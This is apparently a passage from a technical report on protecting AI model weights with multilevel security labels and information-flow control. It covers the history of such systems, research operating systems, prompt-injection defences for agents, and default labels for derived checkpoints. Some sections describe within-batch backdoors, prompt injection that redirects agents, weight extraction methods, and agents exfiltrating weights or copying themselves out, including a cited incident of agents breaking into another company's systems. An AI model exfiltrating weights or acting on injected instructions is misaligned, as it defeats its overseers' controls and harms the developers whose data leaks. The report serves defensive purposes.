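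Outside customers began full tests in late 1989. By then the hardware was ageing, many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, the standard office network. US export controls would also have restricted sales, even to close allies. Lipner cancelled the project in 1990 because he did not expect sales to cover the cost of fixing these problems. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers.

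Compartmented-mode workstations brought labels to the desktop by letting a user have windows with different labels on one screen while the system controlled copying between them. Neumann describes them as a compromise and cites an evaluation of five products, including Sun's Trusted Solaris, against requirements between B1 and B2. Lipner considered them easier to use but "not actually secure". Trusted Solaris lasted longer than most, but in 2014 Lipner could find only specialised uses of it in the national security community.

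### The Military Message Experiment

The most direct evidence on how people cope with the Bell–LaPadula rules comes from the Military Message Experiment. In the late 1970s, staff at the US Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii used an electronic mail system called SIGMA for military messages. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system with no security kernel, but its designers gave it the user interface it would have needed if it had run on one. The experiment could therefore test whether people could work under the rules, regardless of how securely the code enforced them.

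Replying to a message was enough to cause trouble. Suppose an officer reads a Secret message and wants to send an Unclassified reply that says only "Received, will attend":

1. To read the message, the officer's session must have a current level of at least Secret.
2. Sending the reply means writing to an Unclassified object.
3. The star-property allows the write only if Unclassified dominates Secret, which is false.
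4. The system refuses, although the reply contains nothing secret.

The officer could mark the reply Secret, but then a recipient without that clearance could not read it. The officer could also start a new session at Unclassified and type the reply from memory, but this would mean an interruption for every such message. The last option was to declassify the reply through a special procedure, which Lipner, in his statement in Neumann's report, describes as jumping through hoops. The program that does this must be a trusted subject. Lipner concludes from the experiment that a system built on the model was "almost unusable and challenging to use securely" for this kind of mail.

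Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, responded in 1984 with a security model designed for messages. It treats a message as a container whose paragraphs can have lower classifications than the whole, and allows only users with a designated role to lower a marking. This makes the officer's short reply a normal operation with its own rule.

Routine work that involved no decision by a user also required exemptions. MacKenzie and Pottinger give the example of a print spooler, the program that queues documents for printers. It must run at Top Secret to read Top Secret documents, but then it cannot write an Unclassified document to an Unclassified printer's queue. The operator must either provide separate printing software for every label or exempt the spooler. Backup programs and network interfaces raise the same problem. Even the Air Force Data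 Services Center, the clearest success, ran an extension to the Multics mail program that added to the trusted code, and Lipner remembers being sceptical of claims that the addition was small.

AI researchers would often face the officer's problem, for instance when someone who has just inspected a checkpoint wants to tell a colleague outside the enclave that the learning rate was too high.

### Why customers did not buy

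People who worked on these systems blame a small market, slow evaluation, an unusable policy and the exemptions. SCOMP's sales show that the market was small. One reason is that many potential customers had no use for the policy. Banks, for instance, worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure, and few companies classify people and documents as the military does. A developer whom MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed also recalled defence buyers asking for strong security in requests for proposals, then waiving or weakening the requirement.

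Evaluation made products late and expensive. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The evaluators' standards also rose as threats grew, so a vendor that applied later had to spend more for the same rating. Earl Boebert, who managed Honeywell's Multics security work, told Van Vleck that this "criteria creep" killed the whole idea. Customers turned to ordinary products because of the high prices and outdated hardware, so vendors had fewer sales to cover the cost of the next evaluation.

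Slow evaluation cannot explain why people left labels unused on systems they already had. Multics customers received AIM whether or not they wanted it, and Van Vleck reports that business customers struggled to apply military classification to their needs. The Military Message Experiment is stronger evidence against blaming slow evaluation, because its users were military staff who handled classified messages and did not have to wait for an evaluation or pay for a product.

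The remaining two difficulties, the policy and its exemptions, are one problem. The rules are tolerable when work stays at one label and exasperating when information often has to move down. Programmers on the VAX kernel could work for hours in one session, while an officer answering mail might need several downgrades in a morning. Each exemption makes the system easier to use but adds code that can leak data. Before buying anything, a developer can estimate how hard the rules would be to work under by counting how often, in a normal week, staff and programs take something from a job that reads weights and send it somewhere less restricted. Exemptions are manageable if these transfers are a few fixed streams of numbers, but if every researcher makes them many times a day, the developer is likely to repeat the military's experience.

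Cheaper hardware also removed the main reason for multilevel systems. Sharing one computer between classifications made sense when computers were scarce, but by the 1990s an office could put two on a desk. AI accelerators, by contrast, are expensive, and an idle cluster wastes a lot of money, so AI developers will be tempted to run jobs of different sensitivity on the same machines, as the Air Force was in 1970.

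### Neumann's reassessment and the replies to it

In December 2024 Neumann considered whether multilevel security deserved another attempt. The Orange Book assumed that attackers could not compromise the hardware. Later attacks undermined that assumption, including Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Neumann proposes to build on CHERI, which he helped to develop. In this processor design, from SRI International and the University of Cambridge, the hardware checks the bounds and permissions of every pointer a program uses. The proposal has not produced a working multilevel system.

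Even so, he writes that complete multilevel systems and networks "remain a pipe dream" for open environments, though some could be feasible in tightly controlled physical enclaves. He suspects that within ten years national security agencies may need a few of them enough to pay for them.

Neumann attached statements by four colleagues. One of them, the network security researcher Steven Bellovin, calls multilevel security "a security dead end". His main example is a public website. Visitors are Unclassified, so the web server they connect to must be Unclassified too, yet it has to fetch private records for each visitor. Protecting customers from one another would require a separate category for every person and a fully trusted program to assign visitors to categories. Bellovin once tried to build a multilevel system for sensitive data at AT&T, but gave up because it needed guards in too many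 places, written by too many people. He doubts that the approach works even inside the Defense Department.

Lipner largely agrees with Bellovin, and adds that complexity and poor usability rule the model out for almost all applications. Tom Van Vleck writes that multilevel security on a big shared computer was "very expensive, frustrating, and ineffective", and points to the changes at Dockmaster. He helped implement the Multics labels but never used a system with them switched on. Marvin Schaefer, a former chief scientist of the NSA's centre, discusses only limits on covert channels and the specifications for A1, so his statement neither supports nor opposes another attempt.

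Bellovin's website is a fair comparison for an inference server, but his objection is weaker when applied to the weights. All customers use the same model, so one exempt server program can stand between the weights and everyone outside, without a category for each customer. His objection applies fully to customers' prompts and files, which need some other protection.

### What a buyer can get in 2026

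The Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, replaced the Orange Book around 2000. Its certificate for an operating system is weak evidence about the system's labels. In 2014 the US branch of the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited them to tests of narrowly specified features. Lipner also reports that evaluated products had fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones.

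In the same year, STOP was the only system rated B2 or above that customers could still buy. Lipner thought Trusted Solaris and Red Hat's version of Linux with SELinux might have qualified for B1. By then, Sun had moved Trusted Solaris's labels into ordinary Solaris as an option called Trusted Extensions. Neumann noticed that Red Hat still offered a multilevel option in 2024. The choice is narrower for AI work because manufacturers write their accelerator software mainly for Linux. STOP or Solaris could run a machine at the edge of the enclave, but a training cluster will almost certainly run Linux.

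A product listed in 2014 may no longer have a valid certificate in 2026, because Common Criteria certificates normally last five years. The scheme's public website lists current and archived certificates separately. A buyer should look up the exact version on offer and then read its security target, the document that defines what the evaluators examined. If the target does not cover label enforcement, the certificate is not evidence that the star-property works. The buyer should also ask how quickly the vendor delivers security fixes for the labelled configuration, because without patches an evaluated version soon becomes less safe than an ordinary one.

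### Where a weight enclave resembles the successes

Multics worked at the Data Services Center under the conditions its designers had assumed. Trained and trusted operators ran it in a closed machine room, a security officer made the decisions that software could not, and every user had a clearance. A weight enclave can meet the same conditions if the developer owns or fully controls the building and the machines and vets everyone who can log in, but an enclave in a rented cloud region or on a customer's premises does not.

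Work inside the enclave also has to stay at one label for long periods. A training job can do that for weeks, and the ban on interactive coding in Thiergart and colleagues' draft would strengthen the resemblance. A researcher who moves between checkpoints, chat and shared documents is much more like the officers in Hawaii, and should do most of that work outside the enclave.

The largest difference is the network, because a training cluster has thousands of machines constantly exchanging data, whereas the successful systems were mostly single computers. The VAX kernel never gained Ethernet support, and Neumann considers true multilevel networks out of reach until the individual systems are far more trustworthy. Military organisations mostly avoided the problem by running a separate network for each classification and controlling the few connections between them. An AI developer can do the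 same by giving every machine in the enclave the level Weights, using categories only to keep models apart, and allowing downward transfers only at the boundary. The operating system then has to confine individual programs, which Linux can do without its multilevel option.

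## Choosing how finely to track information

If a system labels whole processes, a job that has opened a checkpoint cannot release even a training loss. Designers have tried to avoid this by tracking smaller pieces of data inside a program, but their designs slow programs down, add code that must be trusted, or require programs to be rewritten. Finer tracking helps little with weights because almost everything a model computes depends on them. It is more useful for keeping customers' prompts separate and for controlling what AI agents do with documents.

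### Processes, values and program text

Suppose a job reads a learning rate from a settings file with the level Internal and then opens a checkpoint with the level Weights. It averages the weights and writes both the learning rate and the average to a log.

| What has a label | On a read | On a computation | On a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes and files | The process's label rises to cover the file's label, or the system refuses the read | Nothing changes | The file's label must dominate the process's label |
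| Values in a running program | The value takes the label of its source | The result takes the join of the labels of its inputs | The destination's label must dominate the value's label |
| Variables in the program text | The compiler uses the label the programmer declared for the source | The compiler works out the join for every expression | The compiler rejects the program if any assignment could lower a label |

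With process labels, the log must have the level Weights even if the job writes only the learning rate. A value tracker would let the job write the learning rate to an Internal log but not the average. A compiler that checks labels makes the same distinction before the job starts and rejects any program that could write the average there.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security in 1982 that does not depend on files or labels. Under noninterference, nothing that one user does may affect what another user observes. Suppose Alice may read the weights and Bob may not. Let *a* be everything Alice puts into the system, including secret data, and let *b* be everything Bob puts in. Alice does not interfere with Bob if

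Bob's view(*a*, *b*) = Bob's view(*a*′, *b*) for every *a*, *a*′ and *b*.

A cluster that numbers its jobs in order fails this test. If Bob submits two jobs and they get the numbers 7 and 9, he can tell that Alice submitted one in between. He can tell this without reading any of her files, because his second job would have been number 8 if she had done nothing.

Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs with different secrets, so nobody can confirm it by watching one run. This is a problem for value trackers, which follow only the run in progress.

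### Implicit flows

An implicit flow carries information through a program's choice of what to do, without copying the secret anywhere. In this example, `secret` is 0 or 1, and the other variables start as Public:

```
a = 1
b = 1
if secret == 1:
    a = 0
if a == 1:
    b = 0
print(b)
```

The program prints the secret. A simple tracker misses this because the program only ever assigns the constants 0 and 1, which are Public. A more careful tracker also labels any variable that the program changes inside a branch that depends on a secret, but it misses the leak too:

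- **If the secret is 1,** the program sets `a` to 0 and the tracker marks `a` as secret. The second test fails, so `b` is still 1 and still Public.
- **If the secret is 0,** the program skips the first branch, so `a` is still 1 and Public. The second test succeeds, and the program sets `b` to 0, which is also Public.

Part of the information comes from an assignment that did not happen, so a run-time tracker has nothing to label. The tracker could stop the program whenever a branch that depends on a secret is about to change a Public variable, but here it would stop only when the secret is 1, so whether the program stops would also reveal the secret. A compiler can reject the program because it examines both branches. A process label also prevents the leak, because the process becomes secret when it reads `secret`, and the system then refuses to let it print to a Public destination.

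### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

In military systems, an administrator defines a fixed set of label categories. Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, three research operating systems of the 2000s, also put labels on processes, but they let any program create a category and give that program the right to remove it from data. An application can therefore confine its own untrusted parts without giving any of them power over the whole machine.

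In *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues gave each process two labels. The send label records what the process has received, and the receive label limits what it may accept. Process P can send a message to process Q only if Q's receive label dominates P's send label. After delivery, Q's send label becomes the join of P's and Q's send labels.

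They used this to build a web server that kept each user's data apart. Each idle session took about 1.5 memory pages, or 6 kilobytes. With one session, the server handled more requests per second than Apache, a standard web server, set up to start a separate program for each request. With 10,000 sessions, it was about half as fast. Apache did not authenticate or isolate users in the test, so it had less work to do.

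Asbestos also leaked information through the labels themselves. A process holding a secret could send a message to one of two helpers. That helper's label then rose, which cut it off from less restricted processes. An outsider who noticed which helper had stopped sending messages learned one bit.

HiStar closed that channel by requiring a thread, the unit of execution within a process, to raise its own label before reading more sensitive data. A thread can modify only objects with the same label as its own, apart from categories it owns. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues demonstrated the system with ClamAV, a virus scanner that must read private files but has more than 40,000 lines of code, which few people could audit. A 110-line program called wrap starts the scanner in a new category. The scanner can read the user's files and start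 helper programs, but only wrap can pass on its result. An AI developer could similarly confine an outside supplier's checkpoint converter with a short wrapper that reports only whether the conversion succeeded.

Scanning a 100-megabyte file took 18.7 seconds on both HiStar and Linux, with or without the wrapper. Compiling the HiStar kernel took 6.2 seconds on HiStar and 4.7 on Linux, and starting a small program in the usual Unix way took 1.35 milliseconds on HiStar and 0.18 on Linux. The HiStar kernel, the only code that every application must trust, has 15,200 lines of C. Zeldovich and colleagues say this is about 45% less than the Asbestos kernel, which implies roughly 28,000 lines for Asbestos. The Asbestos web server also relied on trusted programs for the network, the database and logins.

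Flume, from 2007, brought similar labels to ordinary Linux. A confined process cannot make most system calls itself, so it asks a separate monitor program, which checks the labels and opens files on its behalf. Flume's developers moved an existing wiki to it by changing about 2% of the wiki's code, and measured a 43% slowdown for reading pages and 34% for writing them. In *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume and argued that Asbestos's automatic label changes make it inherently prone to leaks. The proof does not cover bugs in Linux, and Flume's trusted code includes the whole Linux kernel as well as the monitor.

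### TaintDroid and Jif

TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues introduced in 2010, tracks values inside Android phone apps. It modifies the virtual machine that runs the apps so that each variable has a 32-bit tag, with one bit for each kind of private data, such as location or contacts. Reading the location sets the location bit, arithmetic combines the tags of its inputs, and TaintDroid checks the tag when an app sends data to the network. It added 14% to the running time of a processor-heavy benchmark. Its trusted code includes the virtual machine, the system libraries and the Linux kernel.

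TaintDroid keeps one tag for a whole array and does not track data inside compiled native code. Both shortcuts would matter for machine learning, because model weights are large arrays and compiled code on accelerators does nearly all the computation. A similar tracker for Python would therefore have to treat each accelerator call as one step and give every output the tags of all the inputs. TaintDroid also ignores implicit flows, so it is better at finding careless apps than at stopping a program written to evade it.

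Jif, a version of Java that Andrew Myers and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, checks the source code. Programmers declare who owns each variable's data and who may read it. The compiler computes a label for every expression and every point in the code, so an assignment inside a branch that depends on secret data counts as secret. Efstathopoulos and colleagues, who took ideas from Jif for Asbestos, note that Jif performs most checks at compile time. Those checks add nothing to the running time, but the developer must trust the compiler, the Java virtual machine and the libraries.

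The larger drawback of a language like Jif is the extra work for programmers. According to *Laminar*, a paper on combining language and operating-system labels, such languages require new types throughout the program, wrappers around standard libraries, and changes to the program's structure. A developer would have to do this work for a training system written in Python, C++ and accelerator code that changes every week. Compile-time checks are more realistic for the few short programs that are allowed to release data from the enclave, such as the filter that sends training losses to a dashboard.

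### Why value tracking gains little for weights

In one layer of a neural network, each output is roughly

h_i = f(W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n + b_i),

where x is the input, W and b are weights, and f is a fixed function. The label of h_i is the join of the labels of everything on the right, so it has at least the level Weights. This holds for every output of the first layer, and later layers can only keep that level or raise it. By the end of the pass, a value tracker has marked every token probability as Weights, as a process label would have done at the start. A terabyte of weights stored as two-byte numbers contains 500 billion numbers, so even a one-byte label on each would add half a terabyte.

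Tracking information more finely would not remove the inference server's need for an exemption, because its outputs really do depend on the weights. A server that satisfied noninterference would give the public the same answers whichever weights it loaded, so it would be useless as a model.

A few values in a training job, such as its name, start time and planned number of steps, do not depend on the weights. Value tracking could release them automatically, but the developer can get the same result by having the scheduler, which never opens a checkpoint, report them from a separate process.

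### Keeping customers in one batch apart

Inference servers usually run several customers' prompts through a model in one batch to make better use of the hardware. Process labels cannot separate those customers' data because one process handles all of it. This is a version of Bellovin's objection to multilevel websites, and fine tracking does help here.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed that someone able to alter a model's architecture could make it pass data between customers in the same batch. They also built a checker that looks for such flows before deployment. It tests for noninterference between customers, which means that no customer's output depends on another customer's input.

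The checker gives each customer a number and follows labels through the model's computation graph, the list of operations that turns inputs into outputs. It would be expensive to record a full set of customers for every number in the model. The checker instead keeps two numbers, the lowest and highest customer whose data could have had an influence:

1. A value from customer 2 starts as (2, 2).
2. When an operation combines values, the result takes the lower of the first numbers and the higher of the second. Combining (1, 1) with (3, 3) gives (1, 3).
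3. Weights start as (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label they meet unchanged.
4. At the end, customer 2's output must have the label (2, 2). Two different numbers mean that customers' data has mixed.

The weights can carry a neutral label because every customer's answer is allowed to depend on them. The checker can therefore ignore the weights and track only the prompts, which should stay separate between customers. A policy for protecting the weights would have to label them as secret, and every output would then carry that label.

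Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the public repository Hugging Face, and none took more than 30 minutes. It proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269, and could not classify the other 1,050. The leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one customer's prompt can slightly change another's result. The checker needs fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation, and each proof holds only for the input sizes it examined. It also does not account for timing. A developer should therefore check every version it deploys and rerun the checker after each conversion to a new format.

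### Flow labels for AI agents

An AI agent reads documents and then acts through tools, such as programs that send email or edit files. A prompt injection is text in a document that tries to redirect the agent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that labels data for both confidentiality and integrity:

- **Read:** FIDES labels what each tool returns. If the label is more restrictive than that of the conversation so far, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name.
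- **Computation:** A model's reply takes the join of the labels of everything in its prompt. A second model without tools can summarise a hidden variable, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
- **Write:** Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels of the decision and its arguments with the tool's policy, and refuses calls that break it.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An agent without label checks carried out 152 injected attacks, while none of the agents with checks carried out any. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed when nobody was attacking them.

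| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 percentage points on average.

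Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such comparisons overstate how much labels limit agents, because in practice an agent without labels has to ask a person to approve each consequential action. PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions that would be refused. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once instead of approving ten separate actions based on it. Using o3-mini and no human approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, against 50.1% for FIDES, 35.5% for an agent with basic labels and 24.3% for one without labels. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

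As agents share work, repeated joins also push labels upwards, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that remember everything they receive. Direct links between agents reduced label creep because fewer intermediaries handled sensitive data, but those links also need monitoring, and their number can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Some label creep was inevitable in every arrangement because the simulation had no way to lower a label, but the comparison still supports limiting tools that open a checkpoint to very few agents.

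More precise tracking through the model offers a limited gain. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs to language-model calls did not affect the output. Even a perfect tracker could remove labels from only about one input in eight. Sightline's method, which uses the model's attention to each input, identified 44–66% of those unused inputs while missing about 1% of real flows. That error rate holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has an incentive to write inputs that do not. The method also tracks only the prompt, so it does not measure how the output depends on the weights.

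### An agent that can read a weight file

FIDES could stop some thefts of weights. Suppose a malicious document tells an agent to open a checkpoint and email it to an outsider. If the tool that opens the file labels its contents correctly, FIDES can refuse the email because the recipient may not read data with that label. However, Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the recipient may read it or the decision came from a trusted context. This lets users share their own private files, but it would also let an agent send weights whenever no untrusted document had influenced it. A developer protecting weights should therefore always require the check on the recipient.

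FIDES fails when a tool can run arbitrary code. It works only if the data each tool may read is known in advance, and it checks labels only between tool calls. A script could open a checkpoint and send it over the network within a single call, before FIDES has a result to label. Costa and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a calendar but not for a command line. The operating system has to confine a command-line tool with a process label.

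FIDES and PRUDENTIA also assume that the planning model is trustworthy, so they are not designed for a model that tries to copy itself out. Gregory and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents took unintended actions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A strict check on recipients would still block a direct copy by such an agent if the tools and labels were sound. It would not block implicit flows, because Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee than noninterference, so an observer can learn something from which tools the agent calls. At one bit per call and one call per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. Keys therefore need to stay out of any agent's reach, even where the labels seem adequate.

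An agent can stay outside the enclave and have the scheduler run a reviewed training or evaluation job and return only approved results. To test this, a defender can place a dummy checkpoint in the enclave, tell the agent to copy it to an internal test address, and confirm that the operating system blocks the copy even with the agent's own label checks turned off.

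## Labelling derived checkpoints and approving releases

A scheduler that returns only approved results needs a sensitivity label for each result. Jobs that read weights write many kinds of file, from a one-line score to a derived checkpoint, which is a model file made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, compression or merging. The simplest rule gives each new file a label that covers everything the job has read so far. This tends to make labels much too restrictive, so a developer also needs default labels for common files and a procedure for lowering a file's label.

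### The high-water mark

The high-water-mark rule is a form of weak tranquillity in which a process's label rises as it reads more sensitive files. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system written for IBM mainframes in the late 1960s, used an early version. When subject s reads object o,

new cur(s) = the join of old cur(s) and L(o),

and every file that s creates afterwards gets the label cur(s).

Suppose a process reads a file marked Secret with the category Crypto. Any files it then creates, including temporary ones, are labelled Secret {Crypto}. If it next reads a file marked Secret {Nuclear}, its new files are labelled Secret {Crypto, Nuclear}. It can no longer write to the temporary files it made earlier, because their label lacks Nuclear. A user cleared only for Nuclear cannot open the new files, even if everything in them came from the Nuclear file.

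Because the high-water mark only moves up, it causes label creep, and most data can end up with the most restrictive label. Suppose a developer takes eight models, each with its own category, merges them in pairs, and keeps merging the results in pairs. The number of categories on each checkpoint doubles every round, so after three rounds a single checkpoint carries all eight, and hardly anyone would be cleared to read it. Label creep weakens security as well as slowing people down. On military systems, some components collected so many labels that no user could open them, so administrators exempted those components from the rules.

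### One job over a week

In this example, a researcher cleared for both Alder and Birch keeps one process open all week. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves.

| Day | What the job does | Job's label afterwards | Label of the new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reads an Internal settings file and starts a log | (Internal, {}) | First log: (Internal, {}) |
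| Monday | Reads Confidential training data and starts another log | (Confidential, {}) | Second log: (Confidential, {}) |
| Tuesday | Opens the Alder checkpoint and plots its loss | (Weights, {Alder}) | Loss plot: (Weights, {Alder}) |
| Wednesday | Trains an adapter for Alder | (Weights, {Alder}) | Adapter: (Weights, {Alder}) |
| Thursday | Opens the Birch checkpoint and plots both models' scores | (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Score plot: (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) |
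| Thursday | Merges the two models | (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Merged checkpoint: (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) |
| Friday | Copies Monday's settings file into an archive | (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) | Copy: (Weights, {Alder, Birch}) |

Friday's copy has the most restrictive label of the week, although the original is still labelled Internal. Labels also depend on the order of work. If the job had opened Birch on Monday, the adapter would have needed both categories, even though it contains nothing from Birch.

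Splitting the work into separate jobs prevents most of this. The scheduler can archive the settings, one job can make Alder's plot and adapter, and another can compare and merge the models. Then only the score plot and the merged checkpoint need both categories, but Alder has to be loaded twice. An assessor can watch for label creep by counting how many new files get each label each month and how many people can read them. If the share of files at the Weights level rises but the share of checkpoints does not, the jobs are probably too broad.

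### What each kind of file carries

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Elias Frantar and colleagues showed in 2022 that they could reduce models of 175 billion parameters to three or four bits per weight with very little loss of accuracy. A four-bit copy is almost as useful as the usual 16-bit file, so it needs the parent's full label. It is also a quarter of the size, so a thief could send it out in a quarter of the time.

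A fine-tuned model retains most of its parent. In 2024 Eliahu Horwitz, Jonathan Kahana and Yedid Hoshen took several fine-tuned versions of the same model and recovered the original weights almost exactly. Their method depended on the versions having been made with a common form of fine-tuning that makes only simple changes to the weights. A developer therefore should not treat fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests as a reason to lower the checkpoint's label.

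Merging can expose one parent to people cleared for the other. If the merged weights M are the average of Alder's weights A and Birch's weights B, then B = 2M − A, so anyone who could read both Alder and the merged file could compute Birch, apart from rounding errors. The merged file therefore needs both parents' categories, even if the merged model performs badly. Its integrity label, by contrast, should be the lower of the parents' two.

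Adapters contain much less of the parent model. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and stores a correction as the product of two thin matrices, P and Q, so that the model computes with W + PQ. For GPT-3, this reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapter does nothing without the base model, but it should keep the base model's label because it contains what the fine-tuning added, which may be the most valuable part, and is small enough to send almost anywhere.

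Optimiser state, the running record that a training algorithm keeps for each weight, often contains a full copy of the model. Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft counted 12 bytes of it per parameter in a standard set-up, including a four-byte, high-precision copy of the weight. A defender should check that the storage rules for checkpoints also cover optimiser state.

Training computes gradients at each step to update the weights. Someone with an old checkpoint and all the later updates could calculate the current checkpoint. Gradients also expose training data, as Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 by reconstructing images and text from them. Gradients should therefore carry the join of the checkpoint's label and the training data's label.

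A large set of activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, needs the checkpoint's label because it can be used to compute weights. Suppose part of a layer multiplies an input of n numbers by an n × n matrix W. If X holds n linearly independent inputs as columns and Y holds the matching outputs, then Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹. With n = 10,000 and two-byte numbers, X and Y together take up 400 megabytes, twice as much as W. Interpretability researchers can easily save that much.

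A summary score reveals almost nothing about the weights, because a percentage with one decimal place has only about 1,000 possible values, or ten bits of information. A file that lists the probability of every possible next token is far more sensitive. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for under $20, using such probabilities from the company's public interface.

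Scores and loss curves can still reveal a secret method. A competitor who sees one loss curve may learn that an unpublished idea works. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that techniques and design knowledge can leak through conversations and visible screens. They add that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them, so a category that protects a method should also go on any checkpoint trained with it.

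These findings support the following defaults:

| File | Default label | When a lower label is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised or fine-tuned model | Parent's label, joined with that of any new training data | The developer has already published the parent and the new data is not sensitive |
| Merged model | Join of all the parents' labels | Every parent's owner agrees |
| Adapter | Base model's label, joined with that of the training data | The base model is public and the adapter adds nothing sensitive |
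| Optimiser state | Checkpoint's label | The developer publishes the checkpoint |
| Gradients | Join of the checkpoint's and training data's labels | The job releases only a summary, such as their average size |
| Activations | Join of the checkpoint's and prompts' labels | A paper needs a small sample |
| Token probabilities | Join of the checkpoint's and prompts' labels | A paper needs a few rounded examples |
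| Summary scores and loss curves | (Confidential, parent's categories) | They reveal no unpublished method |
| Generated text | (Confidential, parent's categories), joined with the prompts' label | The inference server sends it to the customer who asked |

The default labels for scores and text are below the high-water mark of the job that produces them. The job cannot assign these labels itself, so an exempt program has to check the file and lower its label.

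### How inherited labels have worked in government

The US government has long relied on inherited labels. An official with special authority makes an original classification decision when information first needs protection. Anyone with a clearance who later summarises, reproduces or draws on that information in a new document carries the marking over, which is called derivative classification. Written guides specify which marking to use. At an AI developer, Alder's owner would make the original decision, and researchers and the jobs they run would apply the resulting label to everything made from Alder.

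Nearly all classification decisions are derivative. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*, agencies made 58,501 original decisions in fiscal year 2017 and about 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. The office, which oversees the classification system, cautions that the derivative figure is based on agency estimates and is hard to verify. It put the government's total spending on classification that year at $18.39 billion.

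People make many mistakes when they copy markings. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes inspections of five agencies, in which 34% of 161 classified documents had errors or discrepancies. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. A job scheduler can avoid that mistake by recording every file a job opens. Eight of the nine guides that inspectors examined were also deficient in some way, and three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the reader's judgement. These samples are small, but the earlier report also found fewer marking errors at agencies that used marking tools, templates and quality checks.

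The evidence on overclassification depends on which documents people challenge. In fiscal 2024 a government appeals panel ruled on 33 documents that agencies had refused to declassify, and released 20 in full and six in part. The documents included records on Laos from 1961 and Iraq from 1991, which suggests that many labels outlast their original purpose. But people appeal when they expect to win, so the panel's release rate is a poor guide to classified documents in general. Formal challenges to classification decisions mostly fail. Of the 721 that agencies reported in 2017, only 58 succeeded even in part.

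Removing old labels is slow. The panel had about 1,200 appeals waiting in 2024. That year it decided 14, closed 44 for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones. At that pace, it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still treats overclassification as a priority and describes agencies' trials of AI tools for reviewing records. A developer can avoid a similar backlog by giving each label a review date, such as the date a newer model replaces the one the label protects.

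### What a declassification rule has to settle

Declassification is an authorised decision to lower a label or release data to a less restricted place. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the research on it by what a system releases (including how much), who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. A rule that covers only one of these leaves gaps in the other three.

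To specify *what*, a developer can name a function f of the weights, such as the loss on a fixed test set. The program releases only f if, for any two sets of weights w and w′ and the same public inputs,

f(w) = f(w′) implies that the public output is the same for w and w′.

If f is reversible, anyone who knows f(w) can work out w. Under this definition, approving a losslessly compressed checkpoint therefore amounts to approving the original checkpoint.

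Sabelfeld and Sands use a credit card example to show why it matters who chooses the information to be released. Suppose a shop's policy allows it to log four digits of a card number per purchase but does not specify who chooses them. An attacker can ask for different digits each time and collect all 16 in four purchases. Similarly, a researcher who could choose which 20 weights to print each day could keep learning new weights without exceeding a daily limit of 20 numbers. The people who benefit from a release should not be able to choose its contents freely.

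It is easier to decide *where* a label is lowered. Only a designated release program should be able to lower it, and that program should be separate from the job that read the weights. *When* a label is lowered can depend on an event, such as a model's public launch, or on an approval's expiry date.

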